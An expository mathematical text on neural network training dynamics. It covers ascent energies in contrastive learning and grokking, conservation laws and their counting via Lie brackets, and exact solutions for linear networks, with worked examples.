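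Tian (2022), in *Understanding the Role of Nonlinearity in Training Dynamics of Contrastive Learning*, showed that the negative eigenvalues disappear for very large batches if the pair weights come from a suitable similarity function of the unaltered samples. The random alterations then contribute equally to both parts of X_α and cancel. InfoNCE computes its weights from the altered views, so it does not meet this condition.

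The residual is now R = W X_α, which grows with W. The fixed-residual energy trace(R^T W) equals 2E_α, so treating R as a function of W only doubles that energy's gradient.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the orthogonal directions along which data vary most, which are the top eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. If the rows of W must have length one and be orthogonal to each other, maximising E_α is PCA with X_α in place of the covariance matrix. The layers change how training reaches the solution, but E_α is still the quantity to be maximised.

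### A two-dimensional example

Take two samples in the plane. The first has the views (1, 1) and (1.5, 0.5), and the second has (0, 0) and (0.5, -0.5). With α = 1 for both ordered pairs,

X_α = [[1.5, 2.5], [2.5, 1.5]].

Its eigenvalue along (1, 1), the direction that separates the samples, is 4. Along (1, -1), the direction of the alterations, it is -1.

Let the network have one hidden neuron and one output, with W_1 = (p, q) and W_2 = c. Write u = (p + q)/√2 and v = (p - q)/√2 for the components of W_1 along the two eigenvectors. The energy is ½c²(4u² - v²), and its ascent is

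du/dt = 4c²u,  dv/dt = -c²v,  dc/dt = c(4u² - v²).

The useful component grows without limit while the other shrinks. Starting from u = c = 0.1 and v = 0, u and c stay equal and u² = 1/(100 - 8t), which becomes infinite at t = 12.5. In larger networks with R = W X_α, the energy of every layer grows at the rate 4E_α. E_α cannot fall if α is fixed, so any start with positive energy also leads to unlimited growth.

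If both layers are held at norm one and W_1 makes an angle θ with (1, 1), the energy is ½(4 cos²θ - sin²θ), and tan θ shrinks in proportion to e^(-5t). If W_1 starts at (1, 0), the angle is initially 45 degrees and the energy is 0.75. By t = 0.5, the angle is 4.7 degrees and the energy is 1.98, close to its maximum of 2, which is half the top eigenvalue.

### Almost all local maxima are global

Tian proves a general version of this result for linear networks of any depth with |W_l| = 1 in every layer. The theorem requires that α is fixed, that X_α has a positive top eigenvalue, and that A^T A has a single largest eigenvalue, where A = W_N ... W_2 is the product of all layers above the first. Every local maximum that meets these conditions is global, and its energy is half the top eigenvalue of X_α. At such a point each layer has rank one, W_l = v_l v_(l-1)^T, where the v_l are unit vectors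 and v_0 is the top eigenvector of X_α.

The proof first fixes the upper layers, which makes the energy quadratic in the entries of W_1. On the unit sphere, the energy is largest when W_1 is the outer product of the top eigenvectors of A^T A and X_α, so W_1 is rank one. The rest of the energy depends on how much the upper layers shrink the signal from W_1. Layers of norm one avoid shrinking it only if they are all rank one and aligned with each other. Otherwise, some small change to them raises the energy.

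The words "almost all" refer to the condition on A^T A. Tian's counterexample is a single layer for which the top eigenvalue of X_α occurs twice. The rows of W_1 can then be any mixture of the two eigenvectors without lowering the energy from its maximum, so the rank need not be one. A worse exception occurs in networks with three or more layers and a single neuron in the first hidden layer. The upper layers can multiply to zero while W_1 points along a direction with a negative eigenvalue. The energy is zero there and zero or negative nearby, so this is a local maximum far below the global one. Excluding it also requires the largest eigenvalue of A^T A to be positive.

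The theorem describes the maxima but does not prove that training reaches one. In Tian's simulation of a five-layer linear network with fixed α, training quickly reached a maximum. The largest singular value of each layer approached 1 and the second largest fell to 0.

Fixing the norms of the layers keeps only the strongest component, while PCA with perpendicular rows can keep several. In the example above, two 2-by-2 layers that both equal the identity divided by √2 would keep both directions, but their energy is 0.375 instead of 2. Tian points out that changing pair weights might alter this outcome, because they can strengthen weak directions of X_α during training.

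### What normalisation conserves

In practice, normalisation keeps the weights bounded. Contrastive networks often divide each output vector by its length. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's outputs and divides by their standard deviation. In both cases, multiplying an earlier weight matrix W_l by a positive number leaves the result unchanged. The loss therefore has no slope in the direction of W_l, so gradient flow changes W_l only in directions perpendicular to W_l, which keeps |W_l|² constant. Tian proves this for linear and ReLU networks. Batch normalisation, which standardises each neuron's output over a batch, conserves the norm of each neuron's incoming weights separately.

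*An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* (2025) derives such laws from the general rule that gradient flow is perpendicular to any direction in which a symmetry leaves the loss unchanged. In *Neural Mechanics* (2020), normalisation confines the weights to a sphere, and the symmetry of rescaling two layers against each other confines them to a hyperbola. The weights stay exactly on the sphere only without the small constant that implementations add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, as *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) specifies for batch normalisation. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) treats that constant as negligible.

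Normalisation justifies the norm constraint in Tian's theorem, but it also changes the objective. The normalised output W x/|W x| is not linear in x, so ½ trace(W X_α W^T) is no longer the network's energy. The theorem covers a linear network with fixed norms, which is a simplified model of a normalised network.

The imbalances D_l stay constant for any objective that depends on the weights only through W, whatever R is, because the training equation makes (dW_l/dt) W_l^T and W_(l+1)^T (dW_(l+1)/dt) the same matrix. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, define a conservation law as a function that keeps its starting value for every dataset and every starting point. For a two-layer network of 2-by-2 matrices, they list three independent laws, which are the three distinct entries of the symmetric matrix D_1. InfoNCE also conserves the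 imbalances of a linear network, even though its pair weights keep changing and E_α is not exact.

Normalising the final output preserves all of this, because W x/|W x| still depends on the weights only through W. It also adds one conserved quantity, the total of the layer energies, to their already constant differences, because all layer energies grow at the same rate, 2 trace(R^T W), which is now zero.

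Normalising between layers 1 and 2 generally breaks the conservation of D_1. The norm of W_1 stays fixed while that of W_2 can change, so the difference between their energies can change too. Adjacent layers with no normalisation between them keep their imbalance.

### Many maxima with ReLU units

Widening a contrastive network with linear units does not make it learn more patterns. In a single layer where each unit has a weight vector w of length one, the energy for fixed α splits into one term ½ w^T X_α w per unit, so every unit turns towards the same top eigenvector of X_α.

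A ReLU unit passes only the inputs on one side of the plane w·x = 0, so the covariance of what it passes depends on w. In his follow-up, Tian shows that training can stop wherever w is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix it produces, and that there can be many such points. In one example, the inputs are sums of perpendicular patterns, each independently active with probability q and scaled to mean zero and variance one. For a unit that points along one pattern, the eigenvalue is (1 - q)² in that direction and q along the others, so that direction is the top eigenvector if q is below about 0.382. At q = 0.2 the eigenvalues are 0.64 and 0.2, but at q = 0.5 they are 0.25 and 0.5. A point where training can stop is guaranteed to be stable if the gap between the top two eigenvalues there exceeds a measure of how fast the covariance changes as w turns.

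Tian tested the difference between linear and ReLU units on artificial sequences of ten tokens, using a two-layer network with separate units for each position. When each position had three informative tokens and 15 units, the ReLU units learned all three tokens and the linear units did not. When each position had only one informative token, the linear network did better.

### The energy behind grokking

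A similar energy appears in supervised learning. Grokking is delayed generalisation, in which a network fits its training examples early but begins to answer new ones correctly only much later. Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, analyses it in two-layer networks. Let X contain one training input per row, and let Y contain the corresponding labels with the mean of each column subtracted. A hidden neuron with incoming weights w and activation function σ has the energy

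E(w) = ½ |Y^T σ(X w)|²,

which measures how strongly its activity correlates with the labels.

Normally the hidden neurons do not learn separately, because the error depends on all of them. If F holds their activities and V the output weights, the signal sent back to the hidden layer is G = (Y - F V) V^T, with column means removed. When G is proportional to Y Y^T F, each neuron's signal depends only on its own activity, and the neuron exactly ascends E(w), apart from a common factor in speed. Tian finds two situations in which this proportionality holds approximately:

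- Very early in training, if the output weights start near zero and the hidden weights have hardly moved. V then grows as t F^T Y while the error is still close to Y, so G is about t Y Y^T F.
- After the output layer has fitted the labels using random hidden features, if there is a little weight decay, a steady pull of the weights towards zero. A perfect fit would make G vanish, but weight decay leaves a remainder proportional to its own strength. The derivation assumes normally distributed hidden weights, inputs of equal length with nearly equal inner products, and a wide but finite hidden layer.

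Weight decay is therefore sufficient but not necessary for this phase. Tian also uses weight decay to fix the length of w at one, since this ascent is unbounded too.

The formula for E(w) holds for any differentiable activation, but Tian's complete list of its maxima requires a quadratic activation, such as σ(x) = x², and a task built from a group operation, such as adding two numbers modulo M. When M is odd and the training set contains all M² pairs, every local maximum is a wave of a single frequency, and the neurons learn these waves as features. A linear neuron would have the energy ½|Σ_yx w|², whose maximum is the input pattern of the strongest mode. In modular addition this energy is zero for every w, because the centred labels have no linear correlation with the inputs. This is because, for each answer, every number occurs exactly once in each position.

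Tian trained networks with 2,048 hidden neurons to add modulo 71, using 2,016 of the 5,041 pairs. The networks grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without weight decay. The neurons can learn independently only if the matrices F^T F and F F^T, after centring, are nearly diagonal. In runs with 15 random seeds, they stayed diagonal to within 8 per cent.

A random sample of the order of M log M pairs is enough to preserve the maxima, but a higher energy does not guarantee better generalisation. With M = 127 and 20 per cent of the pairs, the Adam optimiser found waves at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002. At 0.005 it found solutions with much higher energy that did not generalise.

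The phase ends when the hidden neurons' activities become correlated. Similar neurons then repel each other, and features the network has already learned drop out of the energy, which leaves maxima only at the features it has not yet learned. Tian does not calculate how long each phase lasts.

### Checking a claimed energy

Four checks separate an exact ascent energy from one that holds for a phase or only for an instant:

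1. List everything that the energy treats as constant, such as the residual, the pair weights, the batch of data or the other neurons.
2. Differentiate the energy again without holding these quantities fixed. If the gradient still matches the training velocity, up to a common positive factor, the energy is exact. The quadratic contrastive loss on a fixed dataset passes this test.
3. If it does not match, look for a bound on how far the fixed quantities drift, and for how long. With such a bound the energy is phase-limited, as E_0 is near zero weights. Without one it is only instantaneous: for InfoNCE, E_α gives the right direction at each moment, but the maxima of today's E_α need not be where training ends.
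4. Check that training really enforces any constraint used to keep the weights bounded, and that the constraint does not change the objective.

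## Finding the conserved quantities and counting them

The imbalances D_l are conserved without the conditions that an ascent energy usually requires, such as small weights or a fixed residual. A few lines of matrix algebra prove this. A second, slightly longer derivation uses the redundancy of the weights and shows where other conserved quantities could come from. Determining whether any others exist is harder, and for linear networks mathematicians have a complete answer only for two layers.

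### Multiplying the equations of adjacent layers

Take the training equation for layer l and multiply it from the right by W_l^T. The extra factor joins the product of the earlier layers:

(dW_l/dt) W_l^T = (W_N ... W_(l+1))^T R (W_l ... W_1)^T.

Then take the equation for layer l+1 and multiply it from the left by W_(l+1)^T. Here the extra factor joins the product of the later layers:

W_(l+1)^T (dW_(l+1)/dt) = (W_N ... W_(l+1))^T R (W_l ... W_1)^T.

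The right-hand sides are the same matrix, M. By the product rule, W_l W_l^T changes at the rate M + M^T, and so does W_(l+1)^T W_(l+1). Their difference is D_l, so dD_l/dt = 0. The residual affects M, but M cancels in the subtraction, so the law holds for all data.

The trace of D_l is the difference between the energies of two adjacent layers, so this difference is constant too. The energy difference between any two layers is also constant, because it is a sum of these adjacent differences.

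Wendin and Altafini prove all the laws at once by placing the weight matrices just below the diagonal of one large block matrix A. The matrix A A^T - A^T A then has the blocks -W_1^T W_1, D_1, ..., D_(N-1), W_N W_N^T along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Only the first and last blocks change during training, because they belong to the input and output, where no neighbouring layer cancels the change. A matrix is normal if it commutes with its transpose, so Wendin and Altafini describe the laws as conservation of "non-normality" at the hidden layers.

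### The same law from a symmetry

Inserting an invertible matrix G and its inverse between two layers leaves the end-to-end matrix unchanged. Choose G close to the identity, G = I + εA, where ε is small and A is any square matrix of the right size. To first order in ε, W_l changes by εA W_l and W_(l+1) changes by -εW_(l+1) A. The loss stays the same, so the velocity of the weights is perpendicular to this direction:

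⟨dW_l/dt, A W_l⟩ = ⟨dW_(l+1)/dt, W_(l+1) A⟩  for every A.

This equation restricts the velocities, but it gives a conserved quantity only if both sides are rates of change of functions of the weights. When A is symmetric, the left side is half the rate of change of ⟨A, W_l W_l^T⟩, and the right side is half the rate of change of ⟨A, W_(l+1)^T W_(l+1)⟩. Hence ⟨A, D_l⟩ is constant for every symmetric A, and because D_l is symmetric, all its entries are constant.

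Some choices of A give familiar conservation laws. If A is the identity, the symmetry enlarges all the weights of one layer and shrinks those of the next, and the difference between the two layers' energies is conserved. If A has a single 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the symmetry rescales the weights into and out of one hidden neuron, and the corresponding diagonal entry of D_l is conserved. Off-diagonal entries of A mix two neurons.

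When A is antisymmetric (A^T = -A), the matrix G is a small rotation of the hidden neurons. The restriction on the velocities still holds, but ⟨A, D_l⟩ is zero for any weights, because the entrywise product of an antisymmetric and a symmetric matrix sums to zero. A layer of d hidden neurons has d(d+1)/2 independent symmetric choices of A and d(d-1)/2 antisymmetric ones, but this construction yields conservation laws only from the symmetric ones.

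### How far Noether's theorem carries over

Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that every continuous symmetry of a mechanical system gives a conserved quantity. Momentum is constant if the laws of motion are the same everywhere in space, and angular momentum is constant if they are the same in every direction. The theorem applies to systems with a Lagrangian, which for a particle is its kinetic energy minus its potential energy. The particle follows a path that makes the integral of the Lagrangian over time stationary, and this implies Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration.

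Głuch and Urbanke used Noether's theorem to explain the balance laws of neural networks. In their account, the symmetries that make weights redundant also give conserved quantities, "effectively cancelling out the extra degrees of freedom". Without these conserved quantities, the redundancy could make training harder to control, because the factors of a bounded matrix can be arbitrarily large.

The parallel with Noether's theorem works well for rescalings of the hidden neurons but fails for rotations. Gradient flow has no inertia and is not a Lagrangian system, so the theorem does not directly apply, as Nguyen and Montúfar point out.

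Let χ be the direction in which a symmetry moves a system. For a particle of mass m, Noether's conserved quantity is m⟨velocity, χ⟩, the momentum along χ, which can take any value depending on the initial push. In gradient flow, ⟨velocity, χ⟩ is always zero. Every symmetry in mechanics gives a conserved quantity because a particle's state includes its velocity as well as its position. Under gradient flow, a network's state is just its weights, so a conserved quantity has to be a function of the weights. A symmetry gives one directly if χ is the gradient of some function h, because then dh/dt = ⟨χ, velocity⟩ = 0.

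By a standard test, a field χ is locally the gradient of a function if it is closed. This means that its cross-derivatives agree, that is, the derivative of χ_i with respect to weight j equals the derivative of χ_j with respect to weight i. The field (-y, x), which rotates the plane, is not closed because its cross-derivatives are -1 and 1. If it were the gradient of a height, one could follow it around a circle, climbing all the way, and arrive back at the starting height, which is impossible.

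Nguyen and Montúfar use closedness to unify earlier attempts to adapt Noether's theorem. *Neural Mechanics* proposed the dot product of the weights and χ as the conserved quantity, subject to an extra condition. For a rotation, this product is always zero, so it is trivially conserved. In other cases, a conserved quantity exists but the dot product is not conserved. Nguyen and Montúfar give the example of the model w_1 e^(2w_2) x, whose output stays the same when w_2 increases by g and w_1 is multiplied by e^(-2g). Here χ = (-2w_1, 1), which is the gradient of w_2 - w_1², so w_2 - w_1² is constant during training. The dot product is w_2 - 2w_1², which is not constant.

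Conversely, every smooth conserved quantity h gives a symmetry, because moving the weights along the gradient of h leaves the loss unchanged, at least for small moves. So there are never more independent conservation laws than independent symmetries.

### A test for any candidate

The symmetry argument finds laws but does not rule out others. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023), in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, approached the question from the opposite side, by asking in which directions training can move the weights. A conservation law has to hold for every dataset, and for any function h of the weights the chain rule gives

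dh/dt = ⟨∇h, velocity⟩,

where ∇h is the gradient of h. So h is a conservation law exactly when, at every point, ∇h is perpendicular to every gradient that the loss could have there. If some dataset gave a nonzero product at some point, h would start to change as soon as one trained the network on that dataset from that point.

In a linear network, a small set of conditions covers every possible dataset. At given weights, the data affect the velocities only through R. A single training pair gives R = (y - W x)x^T, and sums of such terms can produce any matrix of the right size. We therefore only need to check the matrices R that have a single 1 at position (i, j) and zeros elsewhere. For such an R, the training direction is the gradient of W_ij, one entry of the end-to-end matrix. A network with 10 inputs and 3 outputs has 30 conditions to check, regardless of its number of layers.

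The two-weight network has only one condition:

b ∂h/∂a + a ∂h/∂b = 0.

Substituting h = pa² + qab + rb² into the conservation condition gives q(a² + b²) + 2(p + r)ab = 0 for all a and b, so q = 0 and r = -p. The only quadratic conserved quantity is therefore a² - b², up to a constant factor. Marcotte and colleagues automated this search. The conditions are linear in the coefficients of a polynomial h, so a computer can find every polynomial conserved quantity of a chosen degree by solving linear equations.

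The reduction to single entries assumes that the derivative of the loss with respect to the output can point in any direction as the target varies. Marcotte and colleagues show that the squared loss and the two-class logistic loss satisfy this assumption. The cross-entropy loss, common in classification with many classes, does not, because its derivatives with respect to the outputs always sum to zero. The imbalances still stay constant during training, but so does the sum of each column of the last weight matrix, because dW_N/dt = R (W_(N-1) ... W_1)^T and each column of R sums to zero.

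Training on a particular dataset can also conserve quantities that the general laws don't cover. If no training input has a component along some direction v, then R v = 0 and W_1 v never changes. This does not count as a conservation law, because W_1 v can change during training on another dataset.

### From training directions to the number of laws

Counting conservation laws requires a definition of independence, because if h is constant, so are h² and every other function of h. Marcotte and colleagues call a set of laws independent if their gradients are linearly independent at every point. The number of independent laws is then the number of separate restrictions they place on the weights. *Transformative or conservative?* (2025), a follow-up by the same three authors, stated that every other law is locally a function of the laws in a complete independent set. Nguyen and Montúfar found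 a gap in the proof and gave a new proof.

Suppose a network has P weights and the possible training directions at a given setting of the weights span k dimensions. The gradient of every conservation law must be perpendicular to all of these directions, so there can be at most P - k independent laws. The true number can be smaller because a sequence of moves can shift the weights in a direction outside this span. Similarly, a car cannot move directly sideways, but a driver can get it into the parking space beside it by steering back and forth.

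For a network, the counterpart of steering is switching datasets. Let χ_1 and χ_2 be two possible training fields, each assigning a velocity to every setting of the weights. Follow χ_1 for a short time ε, then χ_2, then -χ_1 and finally -χ_2, each for the same time. If the fields vary from place to place, the weights do not quite return to where they started. Up to sign, the displacement is about ε² times the Lie bracket

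[χ_1, χ_2] = (∂χ_1) χ_2 - (∂χ_2) χ_1,

where ∂χ is the matrix of partial derivatives of χ. A conservation law keeps its value during all four moves, so its gradient has to be perpendicular to the bracket as well.

Marcotte and colleagues turn this into a counting procedure:

1. Start with the gradients of the entries W_ij, as fields on the space of weights, and all their linear combinations.
2. Compute the Lie bracket of each starting field with each field found so far, and add the results to the collection.
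3. Repeat until the dimension that the fields span stops growing, both at the weights of interest and at all nearby weights. Together, the fields that this process can produce form the generated Lie algebra.
4. Subtract that dimension from the number of weights.

The result is the exact number of independent conservation laws near the chosen weights, provided that the dimension is the same at all nearby points. The proof uses a theorem of Frobenius twice. If a collection of fields spans a constant dimension q and contains its own brackets, the theorem guarantees P - q independent functions that are constant along all the fields. Applying it to the generated Lie algebra shows that this many laws exist. The second use shows that there are no more. If there were, the directions that keep all the laws constant would contain the training directions and their own brackets, and therefore the whole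 Lie algebra. This is impossible, because those directions would span fewer dimensions than the Lie algebra does.

In the two-weight network, the only starting field is (b, a). Its bracket with itself is zero, so the procedure stops at dimension 1 and gives 2 - 1 = 1 conservation law.

### The complete list for two layers

For two layers, the procedure can be carried out by hand. Let the network have m inputs, r hidden neurons and n outputs. Place W_2 on top of W_1^T to form a matrix Z with n + m rows and r columns, so that each column holds all the outgoing and incoming weights of one hidden neuron. The training equation becomes

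dZ/dt = S Z,  where S = [[0, R], [R^T, 0]].

For fixed R this is linear in Z, and up to sign the bracket of two linear fields comes from the commutator of their matrices. If S' contains another residual R', then

S S' - S' S = [[R R'^T - R' R^T, 0], [0, R^T R' - R'^T R]].

Both nonzero blocks are antisymmetric. They rotate the columns of W_2 and the rows of W_1, so switching between datasets can produce motions that no single residual causes directly. Once these rotations are included, further brackets produce no new matrices, so the procedure stops after one round. The resulting matrices are exactly those S for which the motion dZ/dt = S Z leaves W_2^T W_2 - W_1 W_1^T, which equals -D_1, unchanged.

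Marcotte and colleagues conclude that D_1 contains all the conservation laws of a two-layer linear network. Their theorem requires Z to have the highest rank possible for its size, k = min(r, n + m). The number of independent laws is then

k(2r + 1 - k)/2.

If the hidden layer has at most n + m neurons, the number of independent conserved quantities is r(r + 1)/2, the number of distinct entries in a symmetric r-by-r matrix. Researchers had used these conservation laws for years, but this was the first proof that there are no others.

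Starting weights drawn from a normal distribution satisfy the rank condition with probability one, but exactly balanced weights often do not. When D_1 = 0, Z has the same rank as W_1 and W_2, so its rank cannot exceed the smaller of m and n. The condition may require a higher rank if the hidden layer is wider than that. The entries of D_1 are still constant at such points, but their gradients are no longer independent and the formula does not apply.

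### Wide hidden layers repeat themselves

When the hidden layer has more than n + m neurons, D_1 has more distinct entries than there are independent laws. The matrix D_1 is built from Z, so its rank is at most n + m, which forces relations among its entries. With one input, three hidden neurons and one output, D_1 is a 3-by-3 matrix of rank at most 2, so its determinant is always zero. Five of its six distinct entries therefore generally leave only finitely many possible values for the sixth. The formula with r = 3 and k = 2 also gives five laws.

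The difference grows quickly with width. For 10 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and one output, D_1 has 5,050 distinct entries, but the network has only 1,100 weights and so at most 1,100 independent laws. The formula gives 1,045. Training on any sequence of datasets therefore keeps the weights on a 55-dimensional surface.

For deeper networks, Wendin and Altafini therefore say only that the imbalances provide at most d_1(d_1 + 1)/2 + ... + d_(N-1)(d_(N-1) + 1)/2 invariants, which is the total number of distinct entries in the imbalances.

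### A network whose path is fixed in advance

With one input, two hidden neurons and one output, the laws restrict training as much as they possibly can. Let a_1 and a_2 be the weights into the hidden neurons, and b_1 and b_2 the weights out of them. The residual R is a single number, and the training equation is

da_i/dt = R b_i,  db_i/dt = R a_i,  for i = 1, 2.

The imbalance gives three conserved quantities, a_1² - b_1², a_2² - b_2² and a_1 a_2 - b_1 b_2. Because these are independent, the four weights can move only along a curve. The data determine R, which sets the weights' speed and direction along the curve and where they stop.

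Suppose that training starts at a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), where the three constants are 1, -1 and 0. The curve is

a = (cosh s, sinh s),  b = (sinh s, cosh s),

and the end-to-end weight a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 equals sinh 2s. If the target is 2, the weights stop at s ≈ 0.72, with a ≈ (1.27, 0.79) and b ≈ (0.79, 1.27). If the target is -2, they follow the same curve backwards from the start and stop at s ≈ -0.72.

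This network also shows why independence matters. The quantity a_2 b_1 - a_1 b_2 is also constant, as differentiating it shows, but the other three laws determine it up to sign, because its square equals (a_1 a_2 - b_1 b_2)² - (a_1² - b_1²)(a_2² - b_2²). Counting it as a fourth independent law would wrongly imply that the four weights never move.

### Four symmetries but only three laws

Nguyen and Montúfar use a two-layer network of 2-by-2 matrices, which has eight weights, to show that not every symmetry gives a conservation law. Where the weight matrices are invertible, the four entries of R give four independent training directions, and the other four directions are symmetries. These are a rescaling of each of the two hidden neurons, a stretch that mixes them, and a rotation of the hidden layer. The rescalings and the stretch are the gradients of the three distinct entries of D_1. The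 rotation field is not closed, so it is not the gradient of any function.

That alone does not rule out a fourth law, because a field that is not a gradient can become one after multiplication by a suitable function. For example, the plane rotation (-y, x) becomes locally the gradient of the polar angle when divided by x² + y². The Lie algebra does rule out a fourth law, since one round of brackets raises the dimension from four to five, which leaves only 8 - 5 = 3 laws.

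A short calculation shows the fifth dimension at work. Start with both weight matrices equal to the identity, and consider the residuals

R_1 = [[1, 0], [0, -1]]  and  R_2 = [[0, 1], [1, 0]].

Datasets with very small inputs and very large targets can keep R almost constant at either value. Train for 0.1 units of time with R_1, then with R_2, then with -R_1 and then with -R_2. The end-to-end matrix returns to the identity to within half a per cent, and D_1 stays at zero throughout. But the second layer is now

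W_2 ≈ [[0.998, -0.018], [0.022, 1.002]],

and W_1 is its transpose. The hidden neurons have rotated by about 1.2 degrees. With shorter stages, the leftover error in the end-to-end matrix shrinks faster than the angle, so the rotation is not a by-product of that error. A conservation law must have the same value before and after such a cycle, so it cannot record how far the hidden layer has turned.

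In general, Nguyen and Montúfar prove that the gap between the number of independent symmetries and the number of independent laws equals the number of dimensions that the brackets add to the training directions. A two-layer network whose weight matrices both have rank r, the hidden width, has r² symmetries and r(r + 1)/2 laws. The gap is r(r - 1)/2, which is the number of independent rotations in r dimensions. At a width of 100, the gap is 4,950 out of 10,000 symmetries, so the conserved quantities cancel only about half of the redundancy that Głuch and Urbanke had in mind.

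The gap limits what the laws can predict about the end of training. The two-weight network has no gap. If training starts at the unbalanced point (√3, 0), the final weights must satisfy a² - b² = 3 and ab = 2. The only solution with positive weights is (2, 1), and training converges to it. Nguyen and Montúfar carry out the same calculation for 2-by-2 matrices whose target is a multiple of the identity. If the target is 2I and D_1 starts as the diagonal matrix with entries -3 and 0, the singular values of W_2 must end at 2 and √2, and those of W_1 at 1 and √2. But replacing W_2 by Q W_2 and W_1 by W_1 Q^T, for any rotation or reflection Q, gives another solution with the same D_1. Which of these solutions training reaches depends on the whole path, so it can differ between two datasets with the same best-fitting matrix.

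### What is known for deeper networks

With more than two layers, the training fields are no longer linear in the weights, and their Lie brackets can produce polynomials of ever higher degree, so the Lie algebra they generate might be infinite-dimensional. But at any point, its fields span at most as many dimensions as there are weights, so a computer can still run the counting procedure on a small network.

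Marcotte and colleagues did this for 50 randomly chosen linear architectures with two to five layers and widths between 2 and 6. In every case, the count matched the number of independent laws that the imbalances provide. They also searched directly for quadratic laws in 10 smaller architectures and found only the known ones. This is good evidence that the list is complete at any depth, but they left the proof for more than two layers open.

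Nguyen and Montúfar's paper of September 2026 narrows the range but does not reduce it to a single value. They show that a larger network has all the conservation laws of its parts, and that it has no others if the function computed by the whole determines the function computed by each part. Matrix multiplication does not meet that condition. In a three-layer network, inserting G and its inverse between layers 2 and 3 changes W_2 W_1 but not W_3 W_2 W_1, so the function computed by the whole network does not determine the function computed by the first two layers.

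For N square layers of width d, the number of independent conservation laws cannot exceed the number of independent symmetry directions. Lindsey and Menon showed that, when W has full rank, all the symmetries come from inserting invertible matrices between layers, which gives an upper bound of (N - 1)d² laws. When every layer is invertible, the imbalances supply (N - 1)d(d + 1)/2 independent laws. Three layers of width 2 therefore have between 6 and 8 laws, and experiments by Marcotte and colleagues suggest 6. The two formulas differ by (N - 1)d(d - 1)/2, the number of independent rotations of the hidden layers. The bracket calculation shows that rotations provide no extra laws in a two-layer network, but nobody has yet proved this for deeper networks.

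## Using the conserved quantities to solve the training equation

Each independent conserved quantity removes one unknown from the training equation. The two-weight network has two unknowns, a and b. Since c = a² - b² keeps its starting value, one further number is enough to locate the weights on their hyperbola. A convenient choice is the end-to-end weight u = ab, because it determines the loss. The product rule and the training equation give

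du/dt = b da/dt + a db/dt = (a² + b²)(s - u).

Training changes a² + b², but the identity (a² + b²)² = (a² - b²)² + 4a²b² expresses it through c and u, so

du/dt = √(c² + 4u²) (s - u).

The individual weights no longer appear in the equation, but they follow from u at any moment, because a² = (√(c² + 4u²) + c)/2 and b² = (√(c² + 4u²) - c)/2. With a target of 2, training ends at u = 2. For the unbalanced start (√3, 0), where c = 3, the weights end at (2, 1), as found earlier. For the balanced start (0.1, 0.1), where c = 0, both weights end at √2.

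The imbalance also affects the speed, because the square root is always at least |c|. The unbalanced network reaches half its target at t = 0.21, and the balanced one at t = 1.32.

An exact formula for the unbalanced case comes from the ratio x = b/a. Differentiating it and substituting c gives

dx/dt = s - cx - sx².

This is a Riccati equation, which means that the right-hand side is quadratic in the unknown. For s = 2, c = 3 and x = 0 at the start, the solution is

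b/a = 2(e^(5t) - 1)/(4e^(5t) + 1),

which rises from 0 to ½. Saxe and colleagues treated the unbalanced case with a hyperbolic angle θ, for which b/a = tanh(θ/2).

The equation for u also predicts what happens if the target changes from 2 to -2 after training. In the balanced network the square root is 2|u|, which vanishes at u = 0, so u falls towards zero and never crosses it. The unbalanced network slows near zero but crosses it. It is halfway to the new target at t = 0.41 and ends at (2, -1). Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, found the same contrast in larger two-layer networks. In theory, balanced networks cannot learn such a reversal, but in simulations rounding errors push them past the saddle after a very long delay.

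### A sigmoid for every mode

A network with many modes splits into two-weight networks if its starting weights line up with the data. Suppose the inputs are whitened, and write Σ_yx = U S V^T for the singular value decomposition of the input-output correlations. Choose

W_1 = Q A V^T and W_2 = U B Q^T,

where A and B are diagonal and Q is any orthogonal matrix. The end-to-end matrix is then U BA V^T and the residual is U(S - BA)V^T. Inserting both into the training equation gives

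dA/dt = B(S - AB), dB/dt = A(S - AB),

while U, V and Q stay fixed. These matrices are all diagonal, so every mode has its own pair of weights and never meets the others. *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling* (2026) uses the same calculation to connect linear dynamics with an approximate theory of nonlinear networks.

Saxe and colleagues concentrated on the case where the two weights of a mode are equal. They argued that this is reasonable for small random weights, because the random vectors leading into and out of the hidden layer have similar lengths. With c = 0 and u positive, the equation becomes du/dt = 2u(s - u), whose solution is the sigmoid

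u(t) = s e^(2st)/(e^(2st) - 1 + s/u_0),

where u_0 is the starting value. The time to get from u_0 to a later value u_1 is

t = (1/2s) log[u_1(s - u_0)/(u_0(s - u_1))].

A mode of strength s takes a time of about log(s/ε)/s to grow from a small ε to within ε of its target, so its learning time is of order 1/s, up to a logarithmic factor. For example, modes of strengths 2 and 1 that both start at 0.01 reach half their targets at t = 1.32 and t = 2.30, respectively.

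In 2013, Saxe and colleagues compared this formula with simulations that started from small random weights, without the alignment it assumes. Their dataset paired each of 32 orthogonal input patterns with 1,000 features, generated by passing values down a five-level binary tree with occasional random flips, so that items on neighbouring branches shared more features. The predicted sigmoids reasonably approximated the growth of the modes in a linear network with 32 hidden neurons. They also resembled the curves of a tanh network, although Saxe and colleagues warned that this agreement probably depends on the task. The simulations did not follow the predicted timing exactly, partly because modes that begin out of alignment compete with each other.

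### Deeper networks and the limits on step size

Let a mode pass through N layers with equal weights a, so that u = a^N. Each weight obeys da/dt = a^(N-1)(s - u), and the chain rule gives, for positive u,

du/dt = N u^(2-2/N) (s - u).

With one layer the error decays exponentially, and with two layers the solution is the sigmoid. As the depth grows, the exponent approaches 2, which makes small modes grow more slowly in relative terms, but the factor N speeds up the growth of every mode. In continuous time, the factor N outweighs this slowdown for very deep networks, so the learning time tends to zero.

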